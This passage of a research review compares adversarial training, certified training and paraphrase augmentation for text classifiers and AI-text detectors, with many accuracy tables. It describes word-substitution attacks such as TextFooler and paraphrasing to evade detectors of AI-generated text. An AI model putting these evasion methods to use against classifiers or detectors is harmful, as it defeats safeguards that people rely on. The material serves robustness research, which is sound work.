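Here $X$ is the word vectors of the text. The early points on the path are close to the original, and the later ones are harder. Dropout has to stay the same for all $K$ rounds, because otherwise each round attacks a slightly different network. Keeping it the same raised the score on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, from 69.3 to 71.1.

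On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of RoBERTa-large models trained with FreeLB scored 88.8, against 88.5 for the published RoBERTa result. On development data, RoBERTa-large gained more on the four tasks with little training data (0.5 to 3.6 points) than on the four with more than 60,000 training examples (0.2 to 0.4 points). This pattern fits the idea that the perturbations reduce overfitting, and resembles Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helped on small sets of handwritten digits.

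The small tasks are also the noisiest. On RTE, a small inference task, the gain was 2.5 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 1.2 to 1.7. On the test set of MRPC, the smaller paraphrase-detection task, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues measured robustness only on the word vectors. On CoLA, the largest rise in loss that a search could cause within a small radius was less than a quarter as large after adversarial training as after normal training. They argue that an attacker who can change vectors is strictly stronger than one who can only change words, because the vectors allow changes that no text can produce. This is true only if the radius is large enough to include the vectors of the replacement words. Otherwise, a model can be stable within a small radius of "film" and still change its answer when "movie" replaces it.

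### Larger changes to the word vectors

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested such models against actual word substitutions. They also tested FreeLB++, their version of FreeLB, which removes the limit on the length of the perturbation and searches for more steps (30 on news topics and 10 on IMDB). All the models below are based on BERT, and robust accuracy means accuracy under a TextFooler attack that could change at most 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in a film review.

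| Training | News clean | News robust | IMDB clean | IMDB robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++ had the highest clean and robust accuracy on both datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a general trade-off. However, its robust accuracy on the news dataset was slightly lower than ordinary FreeLB's (41.8% compared with 43.9%) against BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from a language model.

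A trade-off does appear when the perturbations get large enough. Li and colleagues varied the limit on their length on the news task:

| Maximum length | FreeLB clean | FreeLB robust | PGD clean | PGD robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 94.9% | 21.8% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 95.3% | 43.6% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 95.2% | 45.2% |

PGD here means training with ordinary projected gradient descent on the word vectors. Li and colleagues write that clean and robust accuracy both increase with the limit, but FreeLB's clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points when the limit rose from 0.1 to 1. That difference alone could be noise, since the FreeLB model in their main comparison was about as robust as the one with a limit of 0.01 but had 0.7 points lower clean accuracy.

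Their experiment on the number of search steps supports the same conclusion. Clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps, while robust accuracy kept rising until 10 steps with PGD and 30 with FreeLB++. Li and colleagues suggest that after too many steps the perturbed examples no longer resemble the originals, so learning them makes the model worse. In this experiment, the clean accuracy of a vector-trained model depended on how far the search went.

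### Words and vectors compared on the same data

Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT with both kinds of perturbation on two film review datasets, IMDB and MR (single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes). They capped the length of changes to the vectors at 0.003. The attack success rates are averages over four word-substitution attacks.

| Training | IMDB clean | IMDB attack success | MR clean | MR attack success |
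|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.49% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 62.0% |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 56.5% |
| Words, A2T | 92.59% | 59.5% | 83.58% | 56.1% |
| Words, A2T-MLM | 92.70% | 49.2% | 83.90% | 57.2% |
| Words, BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 52.6% | 84.61% | 56.1% |
| Vectors, loss on the label | 93.80% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 60.5% |
| Vectors, consistency loss | 93.24% | 71.4% | 86.49% | 61.5% |

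All three kinds of word substitution lowered clean accuracy on both datasets, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Changing the vectors and training on the correct label raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points on IMDB and 1.3 on MR. MR has only about 1,000 test sentences, so the 1.3-point gain there is roughly 14 sentences.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on word substitutions gives the best robustness and training on changed vectors the best accuracy. The table only partly supports this. Back-translation was by far the most robust method on IMDB and barely lowered clean accuracy, even though it doesn't search for damaging examples. The consistency loss on changed vectors slightly lowered clean accuracy on IMDB. It also transferred poorly to an unfamiliar source of text. After training on MR, its accuracy on Yelp reviews was 81.8%, compared with 87.1% for normal training.

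The effect also differs greatly between attacks, which the averages don't show. On IMDB, changing the vectors using the loss on the label cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0% but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. Yoo and Qi designed A2T to replace at most 10% of the words and to accept only replacements whose vectors are very similar to the original ones. TextFooler has looser limits. Training within a tiny radius may therefore protect a model only against substitutions that barely move the vectors. That would also explain why Li and colleagues got much more protection against TextFooler from longer searches.

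### Why A2T raised clean accuracy in one study and lowered it in another

Yoo and Qi found that word substitutions could also raise clean accuracy, using the same A2T method that lowered it for Altinisik and colleagues. These are their clean accuracies, each from three training runs:

| Dataset | Training examples | Model | Normal | A2T | A2T-MLM | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
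| IMDB | 20,000 | BERT | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% | 93.97% |
| IMDB | 20,000 | RoBERTa | 95.26% | 95.57% | 94.71% | 95.31% |
| MR | 8,500 | BERT | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% | 85.65% |
| MR | 8,500 | RoBERTa | 87.52% | 88.03% | 86.49% | 87.78% |
| Yelp | 30,000 | BERT | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% | 96.46% |
| Yelp | 30,000 | RoBERTa | 97.26% | 97.45% | 96.84% | 97.25% |
| SNLI | 550,000 | BERT | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% | 90.57% |
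| SNLI | 550,000 | RoBERTa | 91.56% | 91.16% | 88.56% | 90.79% |

A2T raised clean accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. A2T-MLM lowered it in all eight, by 1.3 points on average. The two methods differ mainly in where the replacement words come from. A2T takes near neighbours from word vectors adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. Only A2T also requires a minimum similarity between word vectors. A2T-MLM uses a language model's suggestions, and Yoo and Qi attribute its lower accuracy to the false labels that result.

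A2T's two losses were both on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. SNLI is much larger than the other datasets, so there is less overfitting to prevent. A single word also often decides the label in this task. Either difference could explain the losses, and the table doesn't show which one does.

The disagreement with Altinisik and colleagues is harder to explain, because they say they used the published settings. On IMDB, A2T raised BERT's clean accuracy by 0.5 points in Yoo and Qi's original study and lowered it by 0.9 in theirs. The robustness results suggest that the two versions of A2T differed. In the original study, training cut the success rate of the A2T attack on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%. In the later one, the rate fell only from 59.5% to 51.1%, so training hardly protected the model against the attack used in training.

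The attack was also more successful against normally trained BERT in the later study, possibly because its limits on similarity were looser. If so, more of the training examples would have had false labels. The software or the number of queries could also explain the difference, and neither paper settles this. The contrast between A2T and A2T-MLM is better evidence that clean accuracy depends on which substitutions the training uses, and not just on whether it changes words or vectors. That contrast comes from one research team with one training procedure, and it is consistent across four datasets and two models.

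### Certified training

To bound the loss over every allowed combination of substitutions (about $10^{31}$ for a typical IMDB review), Jia and colleagues tracked ranges of values through the network:

1. For each word, collect the vectors of the word and its allowed replacements (at most eight), and find the lowest and highest value of each component. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
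2. For each layer of the network, calculate the lowest and highest value that every unit could take, given the ranges from the layer before.
3. At the output, calculate the highest loss that these ranges allow. If even this loss corresponds to a correct prediction, no allowed combination can fool the model.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of the normal loss $f$ and this upper bound $u$:

$$\sum_{z}\big[(1-\kappa)\,f(z,\theta)+\kappa\,u(z,\theta)\big]$$

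where $z$ is a training example and $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1.

The ranges are wider than they need to be, so the model has to withstand changes that no attacker could make by replacing words. Suppose a word has the vector $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and its only replacement has $(0.4,\,0.5)$. A unit that subtracts the second component from the first gives 0.1 for one word and −0.1 for the other. The box around these two vectors also contains $(0.2,\,0.5)$ and $(0.4,\,0.1)$, which belong to no word, so the calculated range runs from −0.3 to 0.3.

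This protection lowered clean accuracy a lot, from 89% to 81% on IMDB. The method proved that no allowed combination could fool the model on 74.2% of the test reviews, close to the 75% accuracy measured under attack. On SNLI, clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, and accuracy under attack rose from about 41% to 75%.

Jia and colleagues varied the final value of $\kappa$ between 0.01 and 1 and got a trade-off curve between clean accuracy and robustness. Data augmentation could not reach the robust end of that curve, even with 64 randomly altered copies of each review.

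The curve may reflect how the models were trained rather than a limit set by the data. The certified IMDB model classified only 86% of its unmodified training reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the normally trained model reached on test reviews, so it was underfitting. Making the network wider or deeper did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter ranges might. The training schedule also mattered, since using the full boxes from the start instead of enlarging them gradually lowered the share of reviews with a guarantee by 5 points.

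Some of the loss may still come from the size of the perturbation set. Jia and colleagues considered giving every word the same vector as its neighbours, which would guarantee robustness. But neighbours of neighbours would also have to share a vector, making 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary indistinguishable, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Certified training doesn't go that far, because it allows only one replacement per original word, but it still trains the model to ignore many differences at once.

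ASCC, one of the methods in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses a tighter region. It trains on the worst mixture of the vectors of a word and its synonyms, which excludes the corners of the box. It still lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by 4.3 points, and its robust accuracy under a realistic TextFooler attack was only 19.4%, partly because the attacker used a different list of synonyms. When Li and colleagues gave the defence the attacker's list on the news task, robust accuracy rose from 28.2% to 39.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.4%. SAFER and DNE, which also rely on lists of synonyms, showed the same pattern, losing half a point of clean accuracy and gaining about 15 points of robustness.

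Certified training and ASCC both work on vectors, and both lowered clean accuracy far more than A2T's word substitutions did. Whether the perturbation applies to words or vectors therefore matters less than how much variation the model has to ignore and whether that variation carries information about the label.

### Newer encoders and newer defences

Wang and Lin tested whether these results hold for newer models. Their four encoders (models that turn a text into vectors for classification) were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, which dates from 2024. Besides PGD and FreeLB, they tested TAVAT, which keeps a separate starting perturbation for each word in the vocabulary. They also tested two kinds of defence that involve no perturbed inputs:

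- Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct label, for example from 1 to 0.9, and spreads the rest over all the labels.
- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by 10 during training, which softens its probabilities. TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own version, adjusts the divisor to the model's uncertainty about each input.

Averaging their results over the four encoders and four tasks (two on film reviews, one on paraphrase detection and one on inference) gives these changes from normal training, in percentage points:

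| Defence | Change in clean accuracy | Change in accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on word vectors | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| FreeLB | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| TAVAT | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| Label smoothing | +0.1 | +5.8 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.1 | +31.2 |
| TTSO++ | −0.1 | +32.9 |

FreeLB and TAVAT each raised clean accuracy in 13 of the 16 comparisons, so changing the vectors also improves clean accuracy on newer encoders, at least on average. PGD was less reliable and lowered DeBERTa's clean accuracy on all four tasks.

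The gain in robustness mostly does not carry over. Across the three vector methods, accuracy under TextFooler rose by about 5 points for BERT but by only 1 point for the other three encoders. Accuracy under attack averaged about 16% with normal training, so the models remained easy to fool. Wang and Lin found similar results on two multiple-choice tests of common sense, which they ran only with RoBERTa. The largest gain from a vector method on these tests was TAVAT's 4.4 points on questions about social situations, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Training on changed vectors also took 2.2 to 10.2 times as long as normal training, while the defences without perturbations added little training time.

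Temperature scaling appears to improve robustness greatly with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which Wang and Lin attribute to less overconfident predictions. But TextFooler chooses words based on the model's confidence scores, so a defence that changes those scores can hinder the search without making the model any better at handling synonyms. Li and colleagues found an example of this with SAFER, which combines predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text. Robust accuracy on news was 31.8% when SAFER averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted their votes, which gave the attacker less information. Clean accuracy was 94.3% with both methods.

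That leaves FreeLB++ as the strongest case for large gains in robustness without a loss of clean accuracy. Its gains are much larger than those Wang and Lin measured for ordinary FreeLB, probably in part because its search is longer. Wang and Lin used five steps of 0.03, which can move the vectors by at most 0.15 from the starting point, so their nominal limit of 1 had no effect. FreeLB++ took up to 30 steps. The attacks also differed. Li and colleagues capped the share of words that TextFooler could change and the number of queries it could make, while Wang and Lin used its default settings. Testing FreeLB++ on the newer encoders against the unrestricted attack would show how much of its robustness depends on those caps.

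## Does paraphrase augmentation cost text classifiers clean accuracy?

Usually it does, but only a little. In most experiments, training on paraphrases changed a text classifier's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, though some classifiers lost between 2.5 and 12 points. The four views make different predictions about these losses:

- If the conflict is in the data, the loss should be largest where wording helps to predict the label, and more data should not remove it.
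- If limited data and the training method are the cause, the loss should shrink as the training set grows.
- If false labels are the cause, the loss should grow with the share of paraphrases that change the meaning.
- If the kind of perturbation matters, changing words and changing sentence structure should have different effects, even when all the labels are correct.

### Changing the structure or the words

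Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built a syntax-controlled paraphrase generator. They applied ten grammatical templates to the training sentences, filtered out nonsensical results, gave the rest the original labels and retrained an LSTM classifier. For comparison, they did the same with back-translation through Czech. They counted an example as broken if the model got the original right but at least one paraphrase wrong. Crowd workers labelled a sample of the paraphrases that had broken the original model.

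| Paraphrases | Task | Clean accuracy | Broken examples | Workers agree with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Film reviews (SST) | 83.1% → 83.0% | 41.8% → 31.4% | 77.1% |
| Back-translation | Film reviews (SST) | 83.1% → 82.3% | 20.2% → 20.0% | 68.1% |
| Templates | Inference (SICK) | 82.1% → 82.7% | 33.8% → 19.8% | 77.7% |
| Back-translation | Inference (SICK) | 82.1% → 82.0% | 20.4% → 11.2% | 81.0% |

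The only sizeable loss, 0.8 points, came from back-translating film reviews, which also had the least reliable labels. That fits the false-label view, but also the view that the kind of perturbation matters. Back-translation mostly swaps words, for example turning "far more pleasurable" into "much more enjoyable", while the templates mostly rearrange clauses. In a film review, word choice is probably a better indicator of the writer's opinion than clause order.

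The loss may also be noise, since the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. When Altinisik and colleagues later back-translated film reviews for BERT, clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 to 0.3 points.

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, compared two kinds of paraphrase, adding the same number of examples of each. Their models answer a question by marking a span of text in a Wikipedia passage. The paraphrase generator takes a question and a suggested word or phrase to work into it. For ordinary paraphrases, the suggestions came from a database of phrases with similar meanings. For adversarial paraphrases, they came from parts of the passage that contain a plausible wrong answer.

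In one hand-written adversarial test question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The passage says that episodes "have been televised since 1963", and the model changed its answer from 2009 to 1963.

Gan and Ng retrained three models with 25,000 extra questions of each kind. Accuracy here is the share of answers that match the reference answer exactly.

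| Model | Added paraphrases | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the same kind of paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% → 83.8% | 79.9% → 80.9% |
| DrQA | Ordinary | 69.0% → 68.7% | 65.3% → 67.3% |
| BiDAF | Ordinary | 67.7% → 67.5% | 63.8% → 66.2% |
| BERT | Adversarial | 84.0% → 83.3% | 57.1% → 69.6% |
| DrQA | Adversarial | 69.0% → 67.9% | 39.3% → 41.1% |
| BiDAF | Adversarial | 67.7% → 66.2% | 30.4% → 39.3% |

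The ordinary paraphrases lowered clean accuracy by about 0.25 points on average and the adversarial ones by 1.1. The number of added questions cannot explain this difference. One possible cause is that Gan and Ng used a looser similarity threshold for the adversarial paraphrases (0.83 instead of 0.9), so more of them probably changed the question's meaning. Even at a threshold of 0.95, human raters had judged only 78.1% of ordinary paraphrases equivalent to the original.

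The adversarial paraphrases also undermine a useful shortcut, since a model can often find the answer in the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question. A model that relies less on this shortcut will do better on the adversarial questions but may lose some accuracy on ordinary ones, as the conflict view predicts.

The gains on adversarial questions are uncertain because there were only 56 such questions. BERT's 12.5-point gain amounts to seven questions, and DrQA's gain amounts to one.

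### Losses of two to four points

Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, trained models to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Their modifications changed the meaning of both sentences in the same way. For example, they replaced "purpose" and "life" with "measure" and "value" in two matching questions, which should still match. To create pairs that don't match, they combined sentences from two different pairs and inserted shared words. They used adversarial training, with modified pairs making up about 10% of each training batch.

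| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on modified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | QQP | 88.1% → 88.9% | 11.1% → 21.4% |
| DIIN | QQP | 88.7% → 86.9% | 19.6% → 53.6% |
| BERT | QQP | 91.0% → 90.1% | 24.1% → 66.0% |
| BiMPM | MRPC | 73.4% → 73.2% | 1.7% → 36.9% |
| DIIN | MRPC | 76.3% → 76.5% | 24.3% → 63.7% |
| BERT | MRPC | 84.2% → 81.9% | 23.8% → 87.0% |

BERT lost 0.9 points of accuracy on QQP, which has 384,348 training pairs, and 2.3 on MRPC, which has 4,076. This pattern fits the limited-data view, but DIIN's results show the reverse. The false-label view fits BERT's results less well, because BERT lost more accuracy on the dataset with the better labels. Crowd workers agreed with the labels of 88% of the modified MRPC pairs and 79% of the modified QQP pairs.

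A simpler explanation for BERT's lower accuracy on MRPC is that training on artificial non-matching pairs may have taught it to reject only sentences that have little to do with each other. Its accuracy on matching pairs rose from 93.2% to 95.3%, but its accuracy on non-matching pairs fell from 66.4% to 55.2%. The artificial non-matching pairs were much easier than the real ones, since the normally trained BERT classified every artificial pair correctly before any words were replaced.

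*Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) reports the largest losses in clean accuracy among the older studies. Huang and Chang added four paraphrases of every training example and tested the classifier with the template method of Iyyer and colleagues.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Examples broken by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9% → 88.9% | 46.7% → 39.6% |
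| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 84.1% → 80.1% | 52.8% → 35.5% |
| Inference (RTE) | 63.2% → 60.7% | 58.3% → 33.9% |

Huang and Chang's classifiers lost 2.5 to 4 points of clean accuracy, though they call the result "slightly worse". They used four paraphrases per example, so 80% of the training examples were generated text. That can't fully explain the loss, because Iyyer and colleagues used up to ten paraphrases per sentence and lost almost no accuracy.

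The quality of the paraphrases is a likelier cause. Huang and Chang's generator, SynPG, receives a sentence's words without their order and must reconstruct a sensible one. It can therefore confuse who did what to whom, which matters a great deal in inference and paraphrase detection. In a test on general text, raters judged that 23.7% of its outputs were not paraphrases. At that rate, about 19% of the combined training set would be failed paraphrases, although many of them could still have the right label.

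### Weather and alarm queries

*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019) compared augmentation and a consistency loss on the same data. The model is an LSTM that interprets requests to a voice assistant about alarms and the weather. For "What's the weather in Sydney today", it has to identify the intent (find the weather) and tag "Sydney" as a location and "today" as a time. A prediction counts as correct only if the intent and every tag are right. The dataset has 25,000 training queries and 7,000 test queries.

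The researchers translated the training queries into Spanish or Czech and back, and kept up to five paraphrases of each. They copied the intent from the original query, but the tags needed new positions, so they used the original model to tag the paraphrases. They gave the paraphrases a weight of 0.1 in the loss. Clean accuracy on the development set fell by less than one point when they weighted the paraphrases the same as the originals.

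Their consistency loss, called adversarial logit pairing, penalises the squared difference between the model's raw scores for a query and its paraphrase. They also tried clean logit pairing, which applies the same penalty to pairs of unmodified queries that share a label.

The adversarial test sets contain paraphrases of the test queries, generated by three back-translation systems and a noisy autoencoder, a network that reconstructs a sentence from a slightly corrupted internal representation. The table shows the average over all four sets and the result on the autoencoder set alone.

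| Training | Clean | Adversarial average | Autoencoder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.1% | 29.2% | 32.8% |
| Five normal models combined | 88.2% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Augmentation, Spanish | 86.8% | 39.1% | 37.5% |
| Augmentation, Czech | 86.8% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| Augmentation, both languages | 86.4% | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 84.9% | 25.3% | 32.3% |
| Consistency loss, Spanish | 84.7% | 37.2% | 31.7% |
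| Augmentation, both, and consistency loss | 83.6% | 41.3% | 32.6% |

Augmentation with both languages lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raised adversarial accuracy by 11.1 points. Adding the consistency loss lowered clean accuracy by another 2.8 points and raised adversarial accuracy by only 1.0 more.

Einolghozati and colleagues suggest that the consistency loss stops the model from using weakly correlated features, while augmentation leaves them available, which is the mechanism Tsipras and colleagues proposed. However, clean logit pairing lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points without using any paraphrases, almost as much as the Spanish consistency loss did (2.4 points). Much of the drop may therefore come from forcing the raw scores to be alike rather than from the paraphrases. The learning rate could also be responsible, since the researchers lowered it for clean logit pairing.

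The 11.1-point gain exaggerates the benefit of augmentation because the researchers kept only test paraphrases that changed the normal model's predicted intent. Annotators then labelled these by hand and removed meaningless ones. The normal model could be right only where the rewording had changed the true intent (as from "cancel the alarm" to "pause the alarm") or had corrected the model's mistake on the original sentence. A test set built from one model's errors, like this one, favours other models even if they handle paraphrases no better overall. The set also excludes every paraphrase that left the normal model's prediction unchanged, so it misses most of the new errors that augmentation might introduce.

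The gain also depends on the source of the paraphrases. Training on Spanish back-translations raised accuracy by 20.1 points on test paraphrases from the same system, but by only 4.7 points on the autoencoder set. Training on back-translations from both languages raised accuracy on the autoencoder set by 3.2 points. Combining five normally trained models raised it by 2.6 points and also raised clean accuracy.

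### The break-even point

Whether augmentation is worthwhile depends on how often users send the kind of input that it helps with. Let $p$ be the share of real inputs that resemble the adversarial set, $c$ the loss in clean accuracy and $g$ the gain in adversarial accuracy. Overall accuracy rises if

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Augmentation with both languages has $c=0.7$ and $g=11.1$, so it gives a net benefit if more than about 6% of inputs resemble the adversarial set. Adding the consistency loss to augmentation has $c=2.8$ and $g=1.0$, so it gives a further net benefit only if more than about 74% do. The combination beats normal training when the share is above 22%, but augmentation alone is better between 22% and 74%.

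These thresholds are too low if the gain is exaggerated. With the 3.2-point gain measured on the autoencoder set, the threshold for augmentation rises from about 6% to about 18%. The consistency loss lowers accuracy on both the autoencoder set and clean queries, so by this measure it never improves overall accuracy.

The 6% also covers only paraphrases that change the normal model's prediction. Einolghozati and colleagues do not report what proportion of paraphrases do so. If it is one in ten, and augmentation makes no difference to the other nine, the average gain per paraphrase is only about 1.1 points. Augmentation then raises overall accuracy only if more than about 39% of all inputs are paraphrases.

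The same formula gives 20% for BERT with ordinary paraphrases in Gan and Ng's experiment, because the gain was only 1.0 point. The formula gives 5% for BERT with adversarial paraphrases, but few real users would phrase a question in the words next to a wrong answer.

### Gains in clean accuracy

Generated paraphrases can also raise clean accuracy. In *End-to-end Adversarial Sample Generation for Data Augmentation*, Liu and Sun (2023) trained a paraphrase generator to fool a fixed classifier, then added one generated paraphrase of each training example to the training data at a reduced weight. BERT's clean accuracy rose by 1.0 point on IMDB, 4.0 on QQP and 0.1 on SNLI. Its IMDB accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 1.7% to only 12.0%.

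A weak baseline may account for part of these gains. Normally trained BERT scored 84.8% on QQP here, compared with 91.0% in Shi and Huang's experiment, which used a different split of the data. After the 4.0-point gain, it was still more than two points behind. Doubling the training set also doubles the updates in each pass over the data, which can help a model that has not trained long enough.

*Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) compares augmentation methods for BERT on 12 datasets. Back-translation raised clean accuracy on seven and lowered it on five, with an average gain of 6.3%. The largest gains came where the baseline was poor. On a dataset of symptom descriptions, for example, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 89.4%. On SST-2, where the baseline was 87.0%, accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which is about the size of the spread between runs.

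The largest loss was on CoLA, from 74.6% to 70.4%. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and translation systems tend to correct bad grammar. A back-translated sentence may therefore be grammatical but still have the label "ungrammatical". According to the false-label view, this kind of error causes the loss of accuracy.

Inoshita's 2026 experiment with paraphrases from a large language model also found a small gain on SST-2 and a larger one on the 28-emotion task. Augmentation often seems to help most where the original data leave the most to learn.

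### Detectors of AI-generated text

Paraphrasing AI-generated text is an obvious way to evade detectors, so researchers have started training detectors on paraphrases. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with four classes: human text, human text lightly polished by AI, human text heavily rewritten by AI, and text generated by AI. They then used DIPPER, a language model built for paraphrasing, to add one paraphrase of every training text in the three AI classes.

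They report accuracy on the original texts and on a mixture of originals and paraphrases. The table's accuracies on paraphrases alone are calculated from those two figures and the test-set sizes they imply. The last column applies the break-even formula.

| Human sources | AI model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on paraphrases | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 news articles | GPT-4o | 98.1% → 98.6% | 49% → 90% | no loss |
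| 600 news articles | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% → 96.9% | 29% → 92% | 1% |
| 599 short stories | GPT-4o | 96.7% → 94.2% | 74% → 92% | 12% |
| 599 short stories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.7% → 98.9% | 74% → 94% | 4% |
| 204 paper introductions | GPT-4o | 72.9% → 60.8% | 35% → 63% | 31% |
| 204 paper introductions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% → 85.9% | 15% → 83% | 9% |

The smallest dataset had by far the largest losses, as the limited-data view predicts. The 12-point loss is 24 more errors on about 200 test texts. The small test set alone can't explain that many, but an unlucky training run could also have contributed. When Zhao and colleagues also added texts that DIPPER had paraphrased twice, clean accuracy recovered to 71.9% on these introductions but fell from 98.6% to 96.4% on the GPT-4o news articles.

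The labels are also questionable. Zhao and colleagues label each text by how it was produced before paraphrasing, so a lightly polished text keeps that label even after DIPPER has rewritten much of it. But DIPPER is itself an AI model, so a reader could reasonably label the result "heavily rewritten". On the GPT-4o introductions, the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.60 to 0.32 for lightly polished text and from 0.62 to 0.56 for heavily rewritten text. Ambiguity between these two AI classes does not explain why the score for human text also fell, from 0.82 to 0.61.

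The gains on paraphrases may be overstated too, because DIPPER never paraphrased the human texts in training or testing. The detector can therefore learn to treat any trace of DIPPER as a sign of AI involvement. On paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which was not used in training, accuracy still rose from 62.1% to 86.9% for the GPT-4o news articles but fell from 75.4% to 63.3% for the GPT-4o introductions.

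*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) shows how much this omission can matter. The study modified both human and machine texts and tested nine detectors, including RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser. It measured how often a detector gives a machine text a higher score than a human text, where 50% is chance. RADAR's rate rose from 92.1% to 95.6% when only the machine texts were back-translated, but fell to 55.4% when both were. At a threshold that flags 1% of unmodified human texts, RADAR flagged 37% of back-translated human texts. These results cannot show how RADAR's training affected its clean accuracy, because they include no normally trained version for comparison.

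Paraphrase training may not help against other kinds of change either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that paraphrase training generally gave little protection against single-word swaps and inserted sentences, with some exceptions for search models.

### An experiment that could separate the four views

These studies change several things at once, so most of their results fit more than one view. A better experiment would start with a large dataset and generate two kinds of paraphrase, one that changes words and one that changes sentence structure. People would then check every label. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a convenient setup that generates the rewordings once (three in each of seven styles) and reuses them for every training setting.

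The researchers would then train the same model on four versions of the data, with the same number of updates each time:

1. The original texts alone.
2. The originals and word-changing paraphrases with confirmed labels.
3. The originals and structure-changing paraphrases with confirmed labels.
4. The originals and an equal number of unchecked paraphrases, in the same mixture of kinds.

If only the unchecked paraphrases lower clean accuracy, false labels are the cause. If confirmed paraphrases lower it too, repeating the experiment with larger training sets would help to separate the other explanations. A drop in accuracy that shrinks towards zero with more data suggests that limited data was the cause. If the drop levels off instead, the cause may be a conflict in the data or a model that is too simple, and testing a larger model could distinguish those two. A difference between the second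 and third versions would show that the kind of perturbation matters. A conflict in the data explains this effect if the difference persists with more data and is greatest on tasks such as predicting star ratings, where wording helps to predict an uncertain label.

A stricter automatic filter would be cheaper than human checking, but it would also change how varied the paraphrases are. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which trained a detector on filtered paraphrases, found that a looser filter let in paraphrases that changed the meaning and a stricter one removed useful variety.

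The experiment would also need many training runs because the losses are so small. By Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula, detecting a half-point loss when runs vary by half a point takes about 21 runs for each version of the data.

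## Does paraphrase training cost large language models accuracy?

Paraphrase training may slightly reduce large language models' accuracy. In the best-controlled comparison, which tested models that write code, accuracy was on average one percentage point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Other experiments found larger gains and losses, but most had no ordinarily fine-tuned model for comparison or used very few test questions.

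### How sensitive recent models are to rewording

On average, recent language models answer reworded questions nearly as well as the originals. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) modified the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. GPT-4o wrote three kinds of paraphrase: one that changed words, one that changed sentence structure, and one with no restrictions. The table shows the drop in accuracy under the most damaging modification in each group, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

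| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Only GPT-5 lost much accuracy on paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to understand than the originals because they standardise the language, so those written by people could lower accuracy more.

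Averages also hide changes that cancel out. Romanou and colleagues therefore calculate the share of the variance in correctness that arises within questions. On a single test, this share is

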